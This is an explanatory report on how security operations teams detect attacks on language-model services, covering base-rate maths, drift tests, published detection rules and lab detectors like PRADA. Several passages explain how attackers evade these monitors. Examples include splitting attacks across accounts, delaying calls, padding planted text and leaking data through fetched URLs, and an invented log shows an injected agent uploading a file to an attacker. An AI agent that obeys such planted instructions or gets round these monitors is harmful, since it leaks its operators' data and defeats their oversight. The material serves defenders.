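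Sysdig found the fault because its staff made test calls while building detections and looked at the resulting log entries. Any SOC can check for the same fault by sending a deliberately broken call every week and raising an alert if the error code doesn't appear.

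## Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

Even a SOC that logs every prompt correctly has to find a few attacks among a very large number of ordinary requests. The rarity of attacks limits every detector, whatever its method.

### How precision depends on the attack rate

Suppose a service handles *N* requests and a share *p* of them are attacks. A detector catches a share *d* of the attacks (its detection rate) and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless requests (its false-positive rate). It then raises *Npd* true alerts and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

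precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Take a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, 20 of them attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else raises 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is a little under 2%. At five minutes per alert, one day's alerts would take an analyst 85 hours. The detector is nonetheless right about 99.9% of requests. (A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.998% of them.)

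Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about ordinary computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines wrote a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that affected ten records each. This gives the same attack rate as in the example, 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

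For half of its alerts to be real, the detector in the example could raise only 18 false ones a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. Axelsson also took half as the largest tolerable share of false alarms, and he thought even that was optimistic, given studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Several of the intrusion detectors whose published results he compared missed his target by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

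Catching all 20 attacks would raise the detector's precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. A SOC can also raise *p* by running the detector only where attacks are concentrated. If 15 of the 20 attacks arrive in web pages that agents fetch, and those requests make up 1% of traffic, a detector that checks only those requests will raise 13 or 14 true alerts a day and 10 false ones. It would miss the other five attacks, and attackers who learned which requests were checked could switch to other routes.

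Published tests can make detectors look much better than they would be in use, because the tests contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also built several detectors, including a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent had called and how it had behaved. That model's detection and false-positive rates imply a precision of about 80% if half of all runs are attacks. Precision falls to 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, and to 0.4% at a rate of 0.1%.

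Precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A false-positive rate measured on one company's traffic may therefore not apply to another's.

### Counting flags by account

An attacker often sends more than one bad request, so a security operations center can wait for more evidence before it responds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is wasteful because most are false, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies to address this problem.

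For example, the SOC could wait to raise an alert until the detector has flagged three requests from the same account in one day. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each. Two of the accounts belong to attackers, who each send ten attacks and ten harmless requests.

Assume for now that the detector's errors are independent, so that one mistake about an account doesn't make another more likely. The chance of exactly three false flags on a harmless account is C(20,3) × 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷, where C(20,3) = 1,140 is the number of ways to choose 3 requests from 20. This comes to about 1.1 in a million. Across 50,000 accounts, the SOC can expect 0.06 false alerts a day, or one every two and a half weeks.

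| Flags needed for an alert | False alerts per day | Chance of missing a given attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 9 | 1 in 110 million |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1 in 2.7 million |

With three flags, the SOC almost certainly catches both attackers, and about 97% of its alerts are real, even though it uses the same detector that had a precision of 2%. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong for most prompt detectors.

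A harmless user who triggers the detector once tends to trigger it again. A teacher of a security course may paste example attacks into a chatbot all afternoon, and a novelist may begin every prompt by telling the model to play a character. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to resemble prompt injection, though this makes its error rates a poor guide to normal traffic. On a scale from 0 to 1, one detector gave 63% of the prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more, so few of its mistakes were borderline. Among the prompts taken from public collections, it flagged 59% of those with explicit instructions such as "act as a..." and 25% of the others, which means someone who habitually writes such instructions would be flagged every day.

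Suppose that all 1,000 false flags come from 100 such accounts, because the detector flags half of what they send. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but nearly all of the 100 accounts will reach three flags. The SOC then gets about 100 false alerts alongside the two true ones, and precision falls back to 2%.

Older security tools have the same problem. *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms* (Julisch, 2003) found that a few dozen causes generally accounted for over 90% of the alarms on working networks. These causes usually persisted until someone removed them. For example, a busy web server with faulty network software can set off an alarm each time it answers a visitor. Fixing such causes, or filtering out alarms from the harmless ones, reduced later alarms by 70% on average. A SOC could similarly investigate each of the 100 accounts once and then raise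 that account's alarm threshold, but an attacker who stole the key to one of those accounts would then face weaker monitoring.

A detector can also miss the same attack repeatedly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that when prompt-injection detectors miss attacks, they rate them as harmless with near-certainty. A detection rate of 90% might mean that a detector always recognises nine wordings out of ten and never the tenth. An attacker who happened to use the tenth could send it ten times without being flagged. The chance of missing that attacker would be 10%, not 1 in 2.7 million.

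Attackers can defeat the count more directly by using one account per attack. If the 20 attacks come from 20 accounts, no account will reach three flags unless the detector also wrongly flags it at least twice. The chance of even one alert is about 0.3%. Without the count, the detector would have flagged 18 of the attacks.

Network defenders have faced this problem too. In a port scan, an attacker tries to connect to many addresses to find vulnerable servers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes an algorithm that tracks the odds that each source of connections is a scanner. A failed connection raises the odds, a successful one lowers them, and the algorithm decides whether the source is a scanner once the odds cross an upper or lower limit. It usually needed only four or five connection attempts, because scanners guess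 addresses and most of their guesses fail. However, the algorithm treats each network address as a separate source and was not designed to catch scans spread over many addresses.

A SOC that monitors a model can group flags by something harder to replace than an account, such as a payment card, or by similar wording across accounts. But larger groups contain more harmless requests. A business customer whose app sends 20,000 requests a day through one key will collect about 20 false flags a day, even if the errors are independent. The alert threshold therefore has to depend on the group's normal traffic.

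### Anomaly detection in an open world

Instead of a detector that looks for attacks, a SOC could use one that flags departures from a baseline. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why few organisations used anomaly detectors for networks when researchers had published so many. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding something new.

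A program that reads handwritten digits has only ten possible answers, and its developers can give it thousands of examples of each. An anomaly detector typically has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect. But normal network traffic varies enormously, so much unfamiliar traffic is harmless. Mistakes also have more serious consequences than in book recommendation, where a customer can ignore a bad suggestion. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual activity and telling the analyst whether it is harmful.

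This argument applies even more strongly to text sent to a language model. People rarely write the same long prompt twice, so a detector can't treat every new prompt as suspicious. It could instead measure how far each prompt's embedding is from the usual ones, but it would then flag the first customer to write in Basque and miss an attacker who extracted the model with ordinary questions about contract law. It might also miss the instruction hidden on the supplier's web page in the earlier example, which asks an agent to upload a file, because the agent's users make the same request.

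Activity in other parts of an AI system is more predictable. A service account may call one model from one server every night, and an agent that handles refunds may use the same four tools in much the same order. A new tool or an unfamiliar address is stronger evidence of an attack there than an unusual sentence is in a chatbot. Sommer and Paxson recommended keeping a detector's task narrow.

Even detectors that rely on records of tool use become unreliable when engineers change the tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned from both attacks and harmless runs, which is easier than learning from normal runs alone. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for their simple statistical model and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of calls.

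The false alarms occurred because neither detector's training had included unknown tools. In the statistical model, the absence of any familiar tool happened to push every score towards "attack" by a fixed amount. The researchers largely fixed the neural network's false alarms by randomly hiding some tool names during training, which kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%. They also tried a detector that could read unfamiliar tool names, but it still raised more false alarms on some new kinds of work, such as coding, and missed more attacks on others, such as banking.

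Attackers can also weaken a baseline by influencing some of the measurements it relies on. The statistical model relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer planted text would still have fooled an agent.

### Drift and the tests for it

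Machine-learning engineers also watch for changes in traffic, mainly because a model that worked on last year's data may work badly on this year's. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of how people monitor models and distinguishes three kinds of drift. Here, *X* stands for a model's inputs, *Ŷ* for its outputs and *Y* for the correct answers.

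- **Feature drift** is a change in P(*X*), the mix of inputs. For example, more customers start to write in Spanish.
- **Prediction drift** is a change in P(*Ŷ*), the mix of outputs. A spam filter might begin to block twice as many emails.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the correct answer for a given input. Emails about a parcel delivery might once have been mostly genuine and now be mostly scams.

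Concept drift usually makes a model worse, but it is the hardest kind of drift to detect because engineers may not learn the correct answers until weeks later, if ever. Until then, they often have to rely on tests of the model's inputs and outputs.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two samples of a number such as prompt length. For each possible length, it calculates the share of last week's prompts that were no longer than that, and the same share for this week's prompts. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any length. For categories such as language, engineers can use a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected if nothing had changed.

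Another measure is the population stability index. If a category's share was *pᵢ* before and is *qᵢ* now, the index is the sum of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*) over all categories. When the share of Spanish prompts rises from 10% to 25%, the index is 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the distribution is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot. For text, engineers can also train a classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. If it does better than guessing on examples it hasn't seen, the embeddings have changed.

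Significance tests become extremely sensitive on large services. With two samples of 1,000 prompts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 6 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. With two samples of a million, a gap of 0.2 points is enough, and two ordinary days may differ by more than that. Testing 200 measurements every day at that level will also produce about ten daily alarms by chance. Leest and colleagues note that such tests raise too many alerts when engineers don't build in knowledge of what is normal.

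The same test is nearly useless against rare attacks. Twenty requests in a million can change the shares by at most 0.002 percentage points, about a hundredth of the gap required to trigger it. A single prompt injection could not trigger the test, but a copying campaign of 50,000 requests a day could, and so could a poisoned data supplier if enough of the records changed.

A drift alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site where page visits from younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, someone needs to repair the pipeline.

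An attack is one possible cause of a change in how a model is used. Suppose the average prompt to a company's model becomes twice as long over a weekend, and questions about contracts triple. A law firm may have signed up, a competitor may have begun to copy the model, or the company's own developers may have released an app that adds legal documents to each prompt. All three could produce the same distribution of prompt lengths and topics, so a better statistical test would not tell them apart.

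Base rates also matter for drift alarms. Suppose that in one year 52 software releases, 12 large new customers and 2 extraction campaigns each set off one alarm. Before investigating, an analyst should give an alarm about a 3% chance (2 in 66) of being an attack. Ruling out a release raises the chance to about 14% (2 in 14).

### What identity, data sources and release history can settle

The best first step is usually to break down the change by account. If the change disappears when the analyst leaves out the law firm's account, and the sales team confirms that the firm signed up on Friday, the change has a plausible harmless explanation. If it comes from 300 accounts that opened in the same week and ask similar questions, extraction is more likely. The law firm might still be copying the model, or a thief might be using its key, so the analyst should also check the network addresses and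 sign-in records.

The data source matters most for training data and for documents a model retrieves. Records of where each item came from can show that all the changed examples arrived from one supplier or website. A broken pipeline often leaves missing values or the wrong format, which simple validation rules can catch. Leest and colleagues point out that data that breaks these rules may also indicate poisoning. But a careful attacker will keep the format correct, so someone still has to read a sample of the new examples and ask the supplier what changed.

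Release history can show whether the change began when engineers deployed a new model, prompt or tool. The evidence is stronger if the change appears only on servers running the new version. A company that uses a model hosted by an outside provider may not know about every update, but it can send the same test prompts each day with the same settings and compare the answers. If those answers change beyond their normal variation, the model or something around it has probably changed. If they stay the same while the answers to the company's customers change, the cause is more likely to be what those customers are sending.

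Much of this information exists only in chat threads and engineers' personal notes, according to Leest and colleagues, so an analyst may have trouble finding it at night. A matching release can also be a coincidence. If an extraction campaign starts on the same afternoon as a major release, the release explains some of the new traffic, and the analyst can easily overlook the rest. The analyst can check by removing the traffic that the release should have affected and rerunning the drift test on what remains.

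## Detection rules that security teams have published

Companies that sell security software often publish their detection rules, which SOCs can copy or adapt. An entry in one of these libraries usually contains the query, the log it searches, a severity, advice on triage, and a list of harmless activities that might trigger the rule. Anyone can therefore check what a rule would match, but it is much harder to find out how well it works, because entries seldom give a measured detection rate or false-positive rate. Publishing a rule shows only that somebody thought the pattern was worth catching. A later revision is slightly better evidence that the rule works, since people tend to revise a rule after running it on real logs.

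### A stolen key's first fifteen minutes

Elastic, which makes a SIEM, has published a rule for a likely case of LLMjacking. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* searches CloudTrail for two successful events with the same access key:

1. The key calls ListFoundationModels, which returns a list of the models Bedrock offers. The key's ID must begin with AKIA, the prefix of AWS's long-term keys.
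2. Within 15 minutes, the key calls a model through InvokeModel, Converse or the streaming version of either.

Neither event is suspicious on its own, but the two together are unusual for an application in production. Such an application nearly always runs under a role, a set of permissions that AWS grants a program through temporary credentials. It also has little reason to list the available models, because its developers have already chosen one. A thief who has just found a long-term key in somebody's source code has more reason to list them, because they don't yet know what the key can do.

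Elastic rates the alert as high severity, with a risk score of 73. The search runs every 10 minutes and covers the previous 30, so two events up to 15 minutes apart always fall within a single search, with five minutes to spare for late log entries.

Elastic lists only one false positive, a developer who uses a long-term key for local work and is exploring the models for the first time. To rule this out, the analyst finds the key's owner and checks whether the network address and software match that person's usual ones. The analyst also searches source code and build logs for a leaked copy of the key and checks whether a burst of calls followed the first one. Elastic suggests that such developers use roles instead of long-term keys, which would remove the cause of the false alarm.

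A thief can easily evade the rule by skipping the first step, if they already know a model's name, or by waiting 20 minutes before the second. The rule also misses temporary credentials, failed calls like those thieves use to test keys, and calls through bedrock-mantle, which appear in the logs under a different source name. A SOC would need several overlapping rules to cover these cases.

### Rules that watch identity and configuration

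Some of the overlapping rules look for attempts to remove safeguards. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* fires when someone uses a Bedrock API key, a bearer token meant for calling models, to delete a guardrail or a custom model, or to change or delete the invocation-logging settings. The key's default permissions allow such deletions, so someone with a stolen key may well succeed. The rule fires even if AWS refuses the request, because the attempt itself is suspicious. Elastic lists one false positive, which is approved automation that manages Bedrock with an API key.

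Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* is broader than Elastic's rule in that it covers deletion of the logging settings by any user with any credential, but it matches only the delete operation. Elastic's rule also matches the operation that changes the settings, so it could catch an intruder who leaves logging on but stops it from recording text. It would also fire on an employee who used an API key to turn logging on. Splunk warns that administrators may delete the settings during maintenance and suggests an allowlist for them. It tests the rule by replaying a recorded dataset, which confirms that the query works on a known example but doesn't measure how often it would fire at a real company.

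Other rules detect unusual ways of calling models. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* fires when someone uses a long-term key to call models in more than one AWS region. Datadog says attackers generally want to run their own language-model service on the victim's account, and using several regions gives them more capacity. The company added a case for temporary credentials in December 2024 and began searching for Bedrock's own long-term keys in October 2025. These revisions suggest that Datadog is keeping up with changes in how people log in, but they don't show how many attackers the rule has caught.

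Prowler's *No potential LLM jacking activity detected in CloudTrail* measures the variety of API operations instead. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, lists operations related to language models and calculates the share that each identity has used recently. If the list had 20 operations, an application that used two would score 10%, and a thief who tried eight while exploring the account would score 40%. A thief who called only InvokeModel would score 5%, even after ten thousand calls.

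All five rules use the control-plane log, and none needs the text of a prompt. The analyst has to find out who owns the key, where the call came from and whether anyone planned the deletion, much as with the accountant's stolen password. They could do this without knowing how a language model works.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* fires when the same user is denied access to the same model more than three times. Microsoft has published hunting queries for ten common mistakes in setting up agents, such as sharing an agent too widely or leaving it without authentication. A rule in *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* (Graewer, 2026) detects when a new password or certificate is added to an agent's account, which would let an intruder return after the owner had changed the old one.

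Even these familiar rules can mislead people new to AI services. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* notes that CloudTrail labels model calls as read-only because they change nothing in the account. An analyst who filters the log to show only changes, which is sensible in most investigations, will miss all of the thief's model calls.

It makes sense for SOCs to start with stolen keys, because their misuse costs money and leaves clear traces. But rules that detect stolen keys would miss a prompt injection against an employee's agent, because the agent would be using its own key from the expected server.

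### Rules that depend on what the model does

The simplest way to write a rule about behaviour is to use guardrail verdicts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* fires when guardrails flag more than one request from the same user to the same model within an hour. The rule's full title mentions a session, but the query has no session field, so it can combine requests from two unrelated conversations. If a chatbot serves all its customers through one service account, the query may also count flagged requests from two customers as repeated violations by one user.

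*Unified Security Intelligence* (singhabhi, 2025), guidance for Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, avoids this problem by using the application's own logs, which record the end user and session for each request. One rule raises an alert after three failed safety checks in an hour from the same user and session. Another looks for five users who send an identical prompt within an hour. It compares hashes of the prompts, so the SOC doesn't need to store their text. However, attackers can evade this second rule by changing a single character in each prompt, which changes the hash. The rule could also raise false alarms if a harmless button labelled "Summarise this email" sends the same prompt for hundreds of users.

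Parts of the guidance appear untested in practice. The text of the prompt-injection rule describes three attempts in 10 minutes, but the query counts attempts over a day. The rate-limit query filters on a column it never creates, so it cannot run as printed. The article also describes the false-positive rates of the safety-filter and rate-limit rules as very low, but gives no figures.

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model has tools. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude High Risk Filesystem and Exec Tool Invocation* looks for eight tool names, including bash (which runs commands), curl (which transfers data over the network) and write. It rates bash and curl together as critical, because an attacker could use them to download a program and run it. The hourly search doesn't check the order, so it would give the same rating if someone's coding agent used bash at 09:15 and curl at 09:40.

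This rule's description mentions departures from an identity's historical baseline, but the query contains only the fixed list of tools. The query also treats most callers that use an AWS role as human, unless their names contain a specific string that marks them as automated. As Elastic observes, production software usually runs under roles too, so the rule will probably misclassify some programs as people using a command line.

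Splunk reports some findings from production logs in *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* (Soto). A rule that searched prompts for secrets found database passwords, access keys and session credentials in plain text. They were there because people's agents had run commands and the output went back to the model as part of the next prompt, not because people had pasted them in by accident. These were real exposures, but not evidence of an attacker.

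A better rule for prompt injection would flag an agent that reads outside content and then does something new. ARMO, a security vendor, gives the example of an agent that reads 2,400 records from a customer database. The agent had permission to use the database but had not touched it in six weeks, and every check on the prompt had come back clean. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) covers part of this pattern on Macs by alerting when an AI tool contacts an unfamiliar domain. Its long list of exceptions includes Amazon's cloud domains, where anyone can rent storage, so an attacker could receive stolen data there without triggering the rule.

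Elastic also has rules for both steps of data theft by an agent, reading sensitive data and then sending it out. For the first step, its *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) looks for AI tools that open password stores, cloud credentials and similar files. The rule doesn't match if the agent runs an ordinary command to print the file, because the log then records that command's name instead of the AI tool's.

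For the sending half, Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* (2025) looks for a program that was started by an AI tool, compresses or encodes data, and makes an outside connection within 30 seconds. The same running program must do both. A Python script could, but gzip, one of the programs the rule covers, only compresses files. The rule would therefore miss an agent that compressed the customer list with gzip and uploaded it with curl.

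### Sudden token use

Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* calculates the mean and standard deviation of each identity's response lengths and flags the identity if its longest response is more than two standard deviations above the mean. A response that long might result from bulk copying of data, a successful prompt injection or an agent stuck in a loop.

By default, the search covers only one hour, and the "past" responses it uses for comparison include the one being tested. Among *n* values, the largest can be at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* sample standard deviations above their mean. For five values, that limit is 1.79, which is below the threshold of two, so the rule can never fire on an identity with five calls or fewer in the hour. If a busy identity's response lengths followed a bell curve, the chance that at least one of 100 responses would exceed the threshold is about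 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 90%, so the rule would flag most busy applications most hours. Comparing the past hour with the previous two weeks would be better.

The query also checks for token counts only where Bedrock logs them for ordinary calls, although Soto warns that Bedrock logs them elsewhere for streamed calls. Splunk's tool rule checks for tool names only in the format that streamed calls use. A SOC that installed both rules unchanged could miss token use in an application that streams its calls and tool use in one that doesn't.

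Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* sets its threshold for long prompts at 15 standard deviations rather than two, usually with a minimum of 1,000 tokens. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024) uses fixed limits. It triggers when, within one hour, a user makes more than 10 calls, sends at least one prompt of more than 5,000 tokens, and receives responses averaging more than 500 tokens. A coding agent could easily exceed these limits during ordinary work. Elastic labels the rule "Noise: Low" but doesn't publish the number of false alarms behind the label.

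### Hunting in the text of prompts

Threat hunting means searching logs for attacks that no rule has flagged. *From Packets to Intent*, the abstract of a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, proposes using embeddings and perplexity to hunt through conversations with models, but reports no detection rates.

Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. To compare two of these lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, an analyst can calculate their cosine similarity:

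similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a known injection has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. The analyst would read the first prompt and probably skip the second. This method can find a reworded attack that keywords would miss, but it also flags harmless users who write about attacks.

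Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For each token, the model calculates a probability *P* from the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of ln *P* over all tokens)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Some attacks add strings of apparently random characters to a prompt, and the probability of these tokens might average 1 in 5,000. A short string hardly affects the average of a long text. Ten such tokens in a web page of 1,000 raise its perplexity only from 20 to about 21, so the analyst should calculate perplexity separately for short stretches of text. A perplexity check would still miss an instruction in plain English, like the one on the supplier's web page, and would flag passwords, program code and rare languages.

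NOVA, an open-source tool in beta, lets analysts write rules that combine keyword searches, thresholds for similarity in meaning, and a language model's judgement of whether a prompt fits a description. An essay in the AI Incident Database describes prompts as the new indicators of compromise, the term security teams use for evidence of an intrusion, such as a malicious file's fingerprint. Its author wrote NOVA rules for attacks that Anthropic had reported, but had to guess the wording of the prompts because Anthropic had not published the exact text. The rules may therefore match the guessed prompts better than the real ones.

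Keyword searches are cheaper but produce many false alarms. According to CraftedSignal's *AWS Bedrock Claude Abuse and Data Exposure Detection Coverage* (2026), Splunk's list of prompt-injection phrases suits hunting, where an analyst expects to read through harmless results, but is low severity as an alert.

### Changing the rules to suit models

Each agent needs its own baseline. A company-wide baseline would mix people who work office hours with programs that run all night, and Sharad argues in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep* that agents fit neither group. If a SOC judges agents by human standards, it may get many false positives, and if it treats them as ordinary automation, it may miss real anomalies.

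Graewer shows how to build a detection rule from sign-in logs. The query collects the network addresses that each application used over the previous 14 days and flags any successful sign-in from a new one. New agents have no history, so their first sign-ins may raise alerts. For agents that run on changing cloud addresses, the rule may need to compare something broader, such as the network operator.

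Sharad thinks SOCs can use the methods they already apply to employees who misuse their access, but Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, expects detection for agent identities to be "fundamentally different". The published rules mostly support Sharad's view so far, since they use familiar counts, sequences and lists of known addresses. However, they are least convincing where they try to judge a model's behaviour, so Graeber may be right about the harder attacks.

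**Resets at each model release.** The Sentinel guidance lists an application's sudden switch from one model to another as an example of an anomaly, but a planned upgrade looks the same. Elastic lists tests of new models as a false positive for both its guardrail rule and *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*. A new model may also write longer answers, refuse different requests or use tools in a different order, even when there is no attacker.

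The SOC should therefore reset its baselines for tokens, refusals and tool use at each release, but keep those for keys and network addresses, which a new model should not affect. If a baseline takes 14 days to rebuild and the company changes models every month, the rules that rely on it will be unreliable almost half the time. Engineers can shorten the gap by running stored requests through the new model before its release and using the results as a first baseline. They should also check that no known attack was under way during the period the baseline covers, or the attack may be counted as normal activity.

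Splunk's token rule adds 20 points to an identity's risk score, and its tool rule adds 50. Neither raises an alert by itself. If a SOC investigates at 60 points, an identity can reach that threshold by triggering both rules. Scoring suits weak evidence, but repeated false alarms can add up. An application that triggers the hourly token rule by chance three times in a row will also reach 60 points, unless the SOC limits how often each rule can count.

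Elastic's token rule multiplies its three measurements and requires a score above 10, but anything that passes its fixed limits already scores more than 50, so the score sorts alerts without filtering any out. Elastic (2026) makes better use of context in a rule that raises an ordinary malware or suspicious-behaviour alert to critical when an AI coding tool started the program involved. The evidence of harm comes from a conventional detector, and the link to AI only makes the alert more urgent.

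**Alerts grouped by session.** One prompt injection might produce a guardrail warning, a new tool call and a strange network connection. If these reach three analysts as separate alerts, each may dismiss the one they see. In a Microsoft playbook (2026), analysts first establish who used the AI system and when, then what data it accessed, before judging the alert as part of that sequence.

This requires a common session ID. Microsoft's draft format for agent logs has fields for the agent, tool, model, tokens used and session ID, but the session ID is optional.

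A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an analyst who replays a suspicious prompt only once may get a harmless answer. If an attack works 20% of the time, it takes 14 replays to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.8¹⁴ = 0.956). The replays should use the same model, instructions and settings, in a copy of the system whose tools can't do any damage. Microsoft's format has fields for the model's temperature and random seed, which would help analysts reproduce the settings. Detection rules also need repeated tests, because a rule that catches one recorded run of an attack may miss the next if the model uses its tools in a different order.

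### One rule and six log lines

Suppose a SOC wants to protect the research agent that reads suppliers' web pages. The team writes this rule:

```
Within one session, raise an alert if
    the agent reads content from outside the company
    and, within 10 minutes, calls a tool
        that this agent has not used in the past 14 days
```

In the past 14 days, the agent has used only fetch_page and read_file. The SOC runs the rule on six invented log lines from one day:

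| Line | Time | Session | Tool | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | A | fetch_page | A supplier's website |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | A | read_file | The company's price list |
| 3 | 11:30:40 | B | fetch_page | A news site |
| 4 | 11:30:47 | B | create_chart | None |
| 5 | 15:05:11 | C | fetch_page | Another supplier's website |
| 6 | 15:05:18 | C | upload_file | An unfamiliar outside server |

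Session A raises no alert, because the agent has used both tools before. Lines 4 and 6 each raise one.

Line 4 is a false alarm. The analyst reads the session and finds that an employee asked for a chart of the figures in a news article. The release notes show that developers gave the agent two new tools at 11:00, create_chart and upload_file. The upload_file tool is for saving finished reports on the company's own server.

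The obvious correction is to exempt every tool in the current release. That would silence line 4, but it would also silence line 6, where a planted instruction has made the agent send a file to an attacker. Switching the rule off for 24 hours after each release would have the same result. The analyst instead adds a condition about where the data goes:

```
Within one session, raise an alert if
    the agent reads content from outside the company
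    and, within 10 minutes, either
        calls a tool that is not in the current release
            and that this agent has not used in the past 14 days
        or uploads data to an outside server
            to which this agent has not uploaded data in the past 14 days
```

On the same six lines, the new version raises an alert only for line 6. It would also work on an agent that had used upload_file every day for a year, as long as the attacker's server was new to that agent.

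The rule still has a gap. It treats fetching a web page as reading, but fetching also sends out the page's address. A planted instruction could tell the agent to add a customer's name to the end of an address on the attacker's website and fetch that page. An alert for every unfamiliar website would be useless for an agent whose job is to visit them, so the SOC might look for unusually long addresses, or for addresses that contain text from a file the agent has just opened.

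## Laboratory tests of detectors on prompts and queries

Companies rarely publish how often their detection rules catch attacks. Researchers who test detectors in a laboratory usually do, because they supply both the attacks and the harmless traffic and so can count every mistake. Some of these detectors compare a request with earlier ones, while others analyze a single request or the model's internal activity as it answers.

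### Comparing a query with earlier ones

Most of the early experiments tested detectors that protect image classifiers. An attacker who can only send images and read the answers needs many queries to copy the classifier or to find an altered image that fools it. These queries often form an unusual pattern, even though each image may look harmless.

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for model extraction, also called PRADA. It treats pixel values as coordinates and measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the same client sent and the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares the new image with only a selection of earlier ones. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time used artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, which added spikes to the curve.

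Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean. It then calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well a set of numbers fits a bell curve:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢ* *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean, and the *aᵢ* are constants derived from a perfect bell curve. *W* is at most 1, and a low value means a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold that the defender chooses.

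Researchers tested PRADA on models that read handwritten digits and traffic signs, with simulated harmless clients that each sent about 6,000 images. On digits, a threshold of 0.95 gave no false alarms, and PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 140 queries and a third, much slower one after 5,560. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 avoided all false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but produced many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

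Even a quick alarm can come late. The attack that PRADA caught after 140 queries began with 100 ordinary images of digits. A copy trained on those alone already scored 83% for agreement with the original model, against 98% after 102,400 queries. (Traffic signs are harder to learn, and there the copy scored only 32% at the same stage.)

PRADA also depends on how the attacker chooses images. *D-ADD* (2025) retested it against KnockoffNets, an extraction attack that sends ordinary images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing sent to a model that reads digits. The distances no longer revealed the attack, and *D-ADD* concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for this and other newer attacks. PRADA would probably do no better against someone who copies a language model by asking it ordinary questions about contract law.

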